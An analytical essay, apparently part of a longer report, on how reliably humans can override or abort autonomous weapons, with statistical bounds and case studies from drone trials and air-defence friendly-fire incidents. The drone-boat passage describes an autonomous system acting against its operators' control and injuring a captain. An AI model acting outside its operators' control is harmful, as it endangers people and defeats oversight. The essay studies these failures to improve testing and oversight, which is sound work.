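Checking that an override exists is much easier than finding out how often it works, and official procedures do not always require even that check. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that the Pentagon's software acquisition policy has no fixed step for verifying that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before a programme enters its execution phase. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and warn against inferring oversight from an operator's presence alone. They left whether people can supervise such systems to later research, because answering that requires experiments with human subjects.

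*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical score for human control over cyber weapons. Override counts for 30% of the score. A weapon gets 0 for override if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if the abort needs a channel that may be unavailable in operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time, with values in between possible. The rest of the score covers how well the state understands and can predict the weapon, how much time there is to intervene, and whether records survive for an audit.

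Applied to munitions, the override score could rank two weapons in the wrong order. If the hypothetical munition had a perfect link and were otherwise unchanged, it would score 1, but its operators would stop only 61% of wrong attacks (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85). Another munition, which loses its link in 5% of attacks, would score about 0.5. It flies slowly and sends a clear picture, and its operators notice 95% of problems, judge 95% of those correctly and act in time in 98% of the remaining cases. They would stop 84% of wrong attacks (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98).

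Nayak and colleagues do score time separately, from 0 when an action becomes visible only as it becomes irreversible, to 1 when hours or more remain. That range suits some cyber operations. On this scale, 4 seconds and 20 seconds would both score close to 0, although the difference could decide whether an operator can stop a dive. Time also carries a weight of only 10%. The proposal is useful for identifying weapons that nobody can stop, and Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and scores as illustrative. But a high score is little evidence of the override's success rate, because assigning it doesn't require counting successful overrides.

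Testers can measure the missed-override rate in a practical number of trials, because a failure rate of tens of per cent takes far fewer trials to measure than the rates below 1% that designers want from abort logic. Suppose they use the real control station with simulated attacks and make one attack in 50 wrong, without telling the operators when. Producing 100 abort demands would then take 5,000 attacks, which 20 operators could complete in just over four hours each at one minute per attack. If the operators missed 30 of the 100, the 95% upper bound on the missed-override rate would be about 38%, or somewhat higher if a few poor operators accounted for most of the misses.

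Testers should use mistaken attacks that the abort logic has failed to stop. They should log when the mistake became visible, when the operator reacted and when the command reached the munition, so that they can separate transmission delay from the operator's reaction time. *White paper* (2026), a paper on bringing civilian research into defence, calls meaningful human control a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It recommends testing override with real operators over the kind of connection they would have in operation. A trial over a laboratory cable would set the first probability in the chain to 1 and remove most of the transmission delay, so it would overestimate the success rate for a munition at the edge of radio range.

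## Failures in live trials

A live trial tests the detector, the abort logic, the link and the operator together on a moving weapon. Most public knowledge of such trials comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or from manufacturers announcing a success, and both focus on crashes and hits. Many of the reported failures are ordinary mechanical or flight-control faults, which are of little use in judging whether a weapon stops when it should.

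| Trial | What went wrong | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy drone boats, May 2025 | More than a dozen boats rejected their commands and stopped | Software or communications fault, then a fail-safe stop |
| Towed drone boat, June 2025 | The boat switched to autonomous mode and capsized its towboat | Override |
| Strike drones in Alaska, June 2025 | Under jamming, one drone hit a hill and another flew past its target | Communications or detection, undiagnosed at the time |
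| Two drone boats, July 2025 | One boat stalled and another ran into it | Software fault, then detection or abort logic |
| Virtus strike drones, reported October 2025 | All four attempts missed, and a battery caught fire | Unknown for the misses, mechanical for the battery |
| Altius drones, November 2025 | Two aircraft fell to the ground | Ordinary flight fault |
| YFQ-42A jet drone, April 2026 | The aircraft crashed shortly after take-off | Ordinary flight-control fault |

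### Strike drones that missed

Virtus is a loitering munition from Stark, a Berlin start-up founded in 2024. It missed in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces, according to a Financial Times report summarised by DroneXL (2025). Two of the attempts took place at Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that the company brought four drones and launched two, and that both missed "considerably". It adds that one battery apparently burst into flames in mid-air, whereas the Jerusalem Post reports that the aircraft ignited on impact after a battery malfunction. The battery failure was mechanical in both accounts, but nobody appears to have published a cause for the misses.

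The bound for a series without failures also applies to a series without hits. After no hits in four attempts, the 95% upper bound on the hit rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. The trials rule out a hit rate of 90% but not one of 50%, because a munition that hits half the time will miss four times in a row about once in 16 tries. The two Kenyan attempts alone would rule out only rates above 78%. If a single software fault caused all four misses, they count as one attempt, and the bound rises to 95%.

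Some of the misses may also have been missed aborts. Virtus can return to its operator if it detects no target, The Jerusalem Post reports. A drone that lost its target well before impact should have broken off, so flying on would count as a missed abort. A drone that a gust pushed off course in the last second had already passed its abort deadline, so its miss would not count. If abort logic should have caught all four misses, the missed-abort rate would be at least 47% at 95% confidence. If it should have caught none of them, the trials provide no information about aborts. Determining which misses were missed aborts would require a record of what each drone's tracker registered during the approach.

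In December 2025 Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, cited hit probabilities above 90% for Virtus and for HX-2, a rival munition from Helsing, after German evaluations at the Altmark training centre. DroneXL (2026) reports both sets of results. If Virtus had already had a 90% hit rate in the earlier trials, four straight misses would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance, so either the munition or the conditions had probably changed a great deal. The strength of the evidence for the new figure depends on the number of attempts. Ten hits in ten attempts would support a lower bound of 74%, and a lower bound of 90% would require 29 hits in a row.

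The Alaskan trial was harder than most because the testers disrupted the drones' navigation and communication signals. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wanted to know whether cheap long-range attack drones could still find and hit their targets. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) describes two drones that failed. One, from AeroVironment, now called AV, repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other, from Dragoon, flew past its target, crashed and burned. Trent Emeneker, the official in charge, would not name a cause before analysing the data, since jamming and software bugs interact. He said both drones were closer to hitting their targets by the end of the four-day trial.

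This trial is relevant to abort logic because the drone could not find its target. It came down on an empty hillside, which is a fairly good place for a lost munition, but nothing in Albon's account suggests that the designers had planned for this.

### Crashes, and what the makers reply

Altius is a family of drones from Anduril that can carry sensors or warheads. In November 2025, two of them crashed in separate US Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet (about 2,400 metres) and the other spiralled to the ground, according to an Air Force summary that Reuters obtained and DroneXL describes. No cause appears to be public. The crashes were failures of flight and give no information about how well the drones can distinguish military from civilian vehicles.

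The YFQ-42A crash is similar, except that its cause is known. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. This software fault was not in target selection or abort logic.

Flight faults limit how reliably a munition can abort, since it needs working controls to pull out of a dive. If the controls fail in 1 approach in 200, even perfect abort logic cannot bring the missed-abort rate below 0.5%.

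According to DroneXL, Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments, but gave no success rate. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Martin Chomsky quotes a longer reply in which the company wrote "we do fail … a lot", described thousands of tests a year and called such setbacks an essential part of progress. As an example, the company said that engineers had paused an Altius demonstration because a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously, and that the drone flew successfully two days later.

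Stark gave a similar defence. Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials* quotes the company's commitment to "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration" and a source who said Stark was still adapting the British and German versions of Virtus. A source at the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that a firm without failures is probably not pushing hard enough. Another person close to the ministry suggested that an established contractor might have had the same problems at that stage, but in its own test centre, where only its staff would see them.

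This is a fair defence of a development programme. Engineers learn more from a crash than from another easy success, and armies benefit from seeing it happen. The public record may also make start-ups look worse than older firms because more people see their failures.

The argument does not apply to validation. Each fix creates a new version, to which the old trials apply only in part. Anduril also gave the amount of testing but not the number of failures, and the journalists knew of failures but had no total for the testing. Without the company's own failure count, nobody can calculate the real error bound. If the two Altius crashes were the only ones in 2,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate would be about one per 320 hours. If there were ten, it would be about one per 118 hours.

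Anduril also cited the view that an 85% solution in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That is plausible for hit rates, because troops can often launch a second munition after a miss. But if an abort function works 85% of the time, 15 of every 100 attacks that should be stopped will go ahead, and a second launch cannot undo them.

### Boats that stopped, and one that would not

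In May 2025 the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen failed to follow their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The original Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, says the boats rejected their inputs, idled automatically and lay "dead" in the water. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m.

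A software fault made the boats reject their commands, and their automatic fail-safe response, idling, appears to have left them stopped in the water. Idling is sensible for a single boat on open water that cannot process its orders, but with a dozen boats among other vessels, it turned one fault into a collision risk.

As far as is known, nothing ahead of the boats required them to stop, so these stops were false aborts. They could also count as successes for the fail-safe, which halted each boat that could not follow its commands. A dozen independent successes would put the upper bound on the rate of failures to stop at 22%. But if one software fault stopped every boat, the dozen stops count as only one trial, and the bound is 95%.

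Four sailors gave unusually blunt warnings in a routine follow-up report. They complained of continuous security and safety violations and of misguidance by Anduril, and wrote that unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied, in the statement Chomsky quotes, that engineers had fixed the fault before testing resumed. It added that large exercises are the right place to find such problems because they bring together systems built on different assumptions.

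Two months later, during a Navy test off California, one boat stalled, and while officials worked on the software, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. David Jeans, who described the videos for Reuters, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

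The June incident is the clearest public case of a missing override. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the account from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The drone boats had their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off while support vessels towed them out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock, and one boat, running software from the contractor L3Harris, went into autonomous mode while still tied to its towboat.

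In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, which it could not do at the end of a tow line. This rule, meant to prevent collisions, probably caused the erratic manoeuvres that followed. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The boat then turned back towards him, and another captain steered his vessel between them. The man in the water escaped without serious injury.

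About three minutes passed between the boat's first lurch and the rescue, whereas an operator watching a munition dive has perhaps eight seconds to intervene. The captain almost certainly noticed the problem and judged it correctly, but he could not take control of the boat, so his chance of a successful override was zero. The people who could send commands were elsewhere, and one of them had caused the problem.

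Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. Testers could probably have found the weakness in bench tests if the induced faults had included valid commands sent at the wrong moment.

### Missile launches with an operator in charge

In July 2026 the US Air Force announced the first missile launch from one of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. A spokesperson said the missile was inert and the target "digital", meaning the aircraft fired at a simulated target (*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, Air Force Times, 2026).

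In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril said the aircraft took off, its software received a target track, an operator told it to engage, and it fired. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give further details, citing operational security. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, but the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits a pilot defines.

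This design requires the operator's approval, and the trial included one approval. According to Anduril, the software was given the target's track and did not have to find the target. A test of the override would require the operator to give the order and then withdraw it before launch, and nobody has reported that this happened. The Air Force states that the operator keeps command of "the platform" at all times, but the platform is the aircraft, so the statement does not establish whether anyone could have stopped the missile after launch.

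*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a YFQ-44A has since flown under the tactical control of an F-22 fighter. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes the YFQ-42A firing an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. If both types carry out launch orders equally reliably, two successes in two launches put an upper bound of 78% on the rate of failed launch orders, but no bound on the rate of failed orders to stop.

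Turkey and Australia went further in December 2025 by using physical targets. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, reports that a Turkish Kizilelma fired two missiles, one of them at a target drone, and that an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. A real target tests the missile's guidance much better than a simulated one, but the weapon still has little opportunity to choose the wrong aircraft if no other aircraft is nearby.

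### What official testers publish

American operational test reports and allied trials from 2025 and 2026 appear to have produced no public figures on how often autonomous weapons aborted, were waved off by operators, or misidentified something. *Marine Corps Completes the Early Capability Release of OPF-Light* (Vander Velde, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has finished initial operational testing of a light loitering munition for its infantry, but no such figures seem to have followed. After a German army exercise with drone swarms, Stark announced, without giving figures, that the systems "perform reliably".

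The broadest official source is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Its programme entries cover mostly conventional aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles. No entry is devoted to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft or the Navy's drone boats, and none is explicitly about a loitering munition.

The office judged the testing of those established programmes adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. In 10 of 28 system reports, it had too little data for a full assessment. The limitations it found included unrealistic conditions on test ranges, safety restrictions and unvalidated models. Testing is unlikely to be better for newer weapons on faster schedules.

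Official testers sometimes choose to publish the number of tests behind a result. FlightGlobal reports from the same office's findings that one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, an anti-radar missile, succeeded in fiscal 2025. If the tests were comparable, the success rate is below about 86% at 95% confidence. Such figures may become rarer. According to Defense Daily, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked the defence secretary to justify classifying weapons reports that the test office used to make public.

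### Why a good demonstration proves so little

A detector's chance of raising a false alarm depends on how many objects it could mistake for a target. If it accepts 1% of non-targets, it has a 95% chance of getting through a run without a false alarm on a range with five other vehicles, but only a 5% chance over a district with 300.

Bystanders are even rarer on a test range. Resilience Media reports that start-ups took their drones to Kenya partly because the risk to nearby populations makes most British and European airspace unavailable for such tests. Safety rules therefore keep out the people whose presence should trigger an abort. Testers can put dummies beside the target, but they have little reason to show buyers or the press a run that ends without an explosion.

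Targets on a range also tend to be easy to track and identify. If a vehicle stands in the open, without camouflage or nearby decoys, at a position the crew knows beforehand, the software has few chances to lose it or confuse it with another object.

Publishing only some trials can mislead even when every published trial is genuine. A munition that hits half the time has a one-in-eight chance of hitting three times in a row, so a maker that runs ten three-shot demonstrations has a 74% chance of at least one in which every shot hits.

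Reporting hits without aborts can give the more dangerous weapon a higher score. In a hypothetical trial of 20 attacks, three should be aborted because a dummy stands beside the target. One munition aborts those three and hits the target in the other 17, scoring 85% in hits per launch. Another never aborts, hits the target all 20 times and scores 100%.

### A trial report that could support a bound

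A useful trial report would contain:

- the software version, the detection threshold and the abort settings, with any changes between flights
- every attempt, including cancelled launches and excluded runs, and the rule for ending the series that testers fixed beforehand
- the number of abort demands of each kind, such as a lost target or a bystander, and how testers produced them
- for each demand, whether the abort logic or the operator stopped the attack, and how long before the abort deadline
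- the proper attacks that the weapon or the operator broke off
- the non-targets and decoys in view, and how many of them the detector accepted
- the weather, light, terrain and state of the link on each sortie, so that readers can judge which trials were independent
- where the weapon ended up after each abort

In a hypothetical trial, testers stage 150 independent attacks, 60 of which should be stopped. The abort logic misses 6 of the 60, the operator stops 4 of those 6, and the other 2 go ahead. The weapon or the operator also breaks off 9 of the 90 attacks that should go ahead.

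| Error | Cases | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort logic misses an abort demand | 60 | 6 | 19% |
| Operator fails to stop an attack that the abort logic missed | 6 | 2 | 73% |
| Attack goes ahead although it should have stopped | 60 | 2 | 10% |
| Proper attack stops | 90 | 9 | 17% |

The bound for the operator is high because only six attacks got past the abort logic. If the munition hit in 77 of the 81 remaining proper attacks and in both wrong ones, a press release about the same trials could truthfully include a hit rate of 95% (79 of 83 completed attacks).

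Governments could publish the totals in the table and keep the breakdown by weather and target type secret. The totals show how often the safeguards fail without showing what makes them fail. Outsiders would then have an error bound on the failure rate under trial conditions, but they could not adjust it for a different theatre of war.

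## Failures in operational use

Wartime accident investigations can cover details that trial reports rarely include, such as which equipment was broken that day and what the crew believed in the last minute before launch. The fullest public investigations concern air defences rather than loitering munitions, but some air defences come close to the veto design. One example is the Patriot system, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of it. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

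During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found that a series of safeguards had failed.

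| Safeguard | Why it did not prevent the shootdown |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment had a fault and sent no reply |
| Unencrypted identification signal (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves | The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault |
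| Contact with battalion headquarters | The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | Their training stressed fast reactions and trust in the system |

In the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground station sends a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken unit replies. Patriot's software counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew then checked for the same reply, so their check added almost no information.

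The most likely fault was a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. If the unit had lost power, loading the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, because it might not have replied in that mode either. The inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time for a successful override and much longer than the ten seconds that another account gives for a Patriot veto. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had little reason to wait, because Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

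The inquiry called for much tighter classification criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Choosing such criteria means setting a detection threshold. Tighter criteria would have spared the Tornado but increased the risk from any missile that intelligence had overlooked. The inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it used the word to mean that the crew worked largely cut off from headquarters.

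US Central Command put more weight on the Tornado's equipment, attributing the misidentification to the IFF failure and finding that the crew had followed procedures (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British list of eight contributory factors is more useful for prevention, because IFF units will sometimes fail, and a battery that treats every steeply descending aircraft with no IFF response as a missile will eventually shoot down another friendly one.

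### An order that launched a missile

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire. Hawley describes how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired automatically. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted position, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

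The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The software worked as designed, but the precaution had made "ready" the last step before launch, and the name did not suggest firing. A model checker could have found the path from standby to launch in seconds if engineers had specified that no missile may launch without a separate order to engage.

Two batteries had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The same interference may have misled both, so the second battery's report was not necessarily independent confirmation. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but did not specify how in its public summary. It took more than 20 months to release the findings, and a spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, as Ricks (2004)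 reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

### Hawley on unwarranted trust

Hawley regards both shootdowns as accidents waiting to happen. Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found Patriot's automatic logic too "brittle", or unreliable in unusual situations, for use against aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance to crews not to use the automatic mode.

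Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control each step of an engagement, so the Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 and was very pleased with the results. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdown followed, and confidence in the system grew. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of supervising such automation, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. After the 2003 shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest why that is hard.

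The crews' trust had some basis. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, while about 60 Patriot units were operating.

| Way of counting the two shootdowns | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
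|---|---|---|
| Per coalition sortie (41,000) | 1 in 20,500 | About 1 in 6,500 |
| Per Patriot engagement (11) | 18% | 47% |

These bounds treat sorties and engagements as independent, which they were not. The two rates still differ because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, just as most of a detector's reports are false where tanks are rare. A crew member who sees "missile" on the screen needs the second rate, and years of drills against simulated missiles would not have taught it. The board similarly estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could be expected.

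The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control through changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better data sharing between air defences, and repairs to the Mode 4 system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this known weakness had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. The British recommendations included an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

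Hawley agrees that more oversight is needed but doubts that giving people the controls is enough to provide it. He considers humans very poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He favors training crews on difficult cases until they know when to distrust the system. He does not oppose automation itself, since a salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving each shot.

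By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that courses were not substantially longer and that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The quickest and crudest remedy had come after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Ballistic missiles often arrive before such permission can be obtained, but luckily Iraq launched no more that needed to be intercepted.

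### Correct data, wrong reading

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The data correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members in the control room reported that it was descending and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

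One operator had seen a military code. Investigators concluded that it probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at the airfield the airliner had just taken off from, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at that spot. After someone called out "F-14", the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than four minutes between identifying the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

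Like the Patriot shootdowns, the Vincennes shootdown involved a weakness in the system, although the crew also made a mistake. The operators' screens showed altitude as a number but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so they had to compare successive readings during a battle. Vincennes would have passed a test of its radar alone, and only a test with a busy crew at the screens could have exposed this weakness. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to military accidents, uses both Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns as cases.

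### The Gettysburg's missing identification

Aegis was involved again on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile struck. The second missile missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

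The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the carrier group that night. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks, as had Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The people on watch did not know IFF was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. As with the Tornado, they treated the lack of an IFF reply as evidence about the aircraft.

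Other sources of information failed in the same hour. The cruiser Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, so its crew had little practice working with the jets they were supposed to protect.

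Aegis apparently had a safeguard against this mistake. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically challenges a target before firing and will not shoot if it receives a valid encrypted reply. The safeguard does not work if the reply fails to reach it. Eyer says that replies, position reports and electronic-warfare messages tended to get stuck in the ship's command software. One operator had received a valid reply from the jet earlier, but the ship then lost track of the jet while the ship's radar coverage was reduced. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud.

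Eyer wrote before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are weaker evidence than the investigation. The official findings support the general picture. Investigators recorded that the ship's equipment sometimes failed to display encrypted replies, and a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. A second Aegis ship with the same software could therefore have been a poor check on the first. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

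Investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's systems. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their conclusion that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, cohesion and a failure to speak up, but leaves out the faulty equipment. Even a better crew would have had a firing block that failed to protect any friendly aircraft whose reply went missing, but someone who read only the summary would conclude that improving the crew was the whole remedy.

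### Stopping a missile already in flight

Operators could have cancelled some of these attacks after launch. Hawley notes that a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so, finding that he had enough evidence to end the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The crews thought they were shooting at a ballistic missile, and he doubts that even afterwards they knew for certain they had hit a jet. An abort button helps only if new information during the flight makes the operator doubt the target. In the Vincennes case, the missiles took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner, which left very little time for such information to arrive.

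On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, an officer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile, and a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". Both launches were between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to the Navy. Air Force Times reports that the officer supervising the battle for the carrier group gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

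In American air-defence doctrine, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue to their targets, whereas "hold fire" includes destroying them if the equipment allows it. Only a very fast "hold fire" could have helped the first jet. Either order might have been enough to protect the second jet, because its crew saw the first missile explode before the second missile left the ship. Investigators found that the admiral commanding the carrier group should have stopped the second shot.

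It is less clear why the second missile missed. The jet's crew used afterburner to get away, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. They then saw it explode in the water. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", but none of the other accounts mentions this, and no account says that the cruiser's crew ordered it. The event was a late but successful override if somebody on the cruiser switched the missile off, but a missed abort that happened to hurt nobody if the jet outran it.

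In a missile test in June 2017, a sailor mistakenly labelled the target, a ballistic missile, as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor chasing it destroyed itself, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). This false abort shows that an in-flight abort function can work but acts on the target's label whether or not the label is correct. Gettysburg fired different missiles, so the test does not establish what her crew could have done.

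### Submunitions that should destroy themselves

The CBU-105, an American cluster bomb, has an automatic fallback for warheads that find no target. The bomb releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four disc-shaped warheads called skeets. A skeet scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors as it spins through the air, and fires a metal slug at any vehicle it detects. If it finds none within a few seconds, it should destroy itself, and a backup timer should disarm any skeet that reaches the ground intact.

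The manufacturer, Textron, cited tests in which fewer than 1% of the skeets remained as dangerous unexploded ordnance. That figure mattered for sales because American law allowed exports only of cluster munitions that left no more than 1% unexploded. In 2015 and 2016, Human Rights Watch investigated attacks by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen and documented canisters on the ground with unexploded skeets still attached. It concluded that the weapon did not appear to meet the export standard.

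The finds prove that the self-destruct fallback can fail, and they suggest why. Designers meant it for a skeet in flight, so it may never start in one that stays in its canister. Tests that count only properly released skeets would miss this failure.

The finds can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside the coalition knows how many bombs it dropped. Each bomb contains 40 skeets, so four unexploded skeets would mean a failure rate of 10% if the coalition dropped one bomb in the area, 1% if it dropped ten and 0.25% if it dropped forty. Investigators may also miss duds that residents have removed or sand has covered, which would make the true number higher. But they tend to go where people have reported duds, so the sites they visit are probably worse than average.

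The test claim also has weaknesses. A 1% bound requires 299 trials without a failure, which would take eight bombs if every skeet counted separately, but thirty if the four skeets in a canister tended to fail together. The 1% is also a rate across all skeets, including those that hit a vehicle and never need to destroy themselves. If half of the skeets hit a vehicle, the self-destruct fallback could fail in 2% of the cases where it is needed.

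Even a perfect fallback would not stop a skeet from striking a civilian vehicle, such as a farmer's lorry, because the fallback acts only when the skeet finds no vehicle. If performance is measured by counting duds, such a strike is recorded as a success.

### Autonomous final guidance in Ukraine

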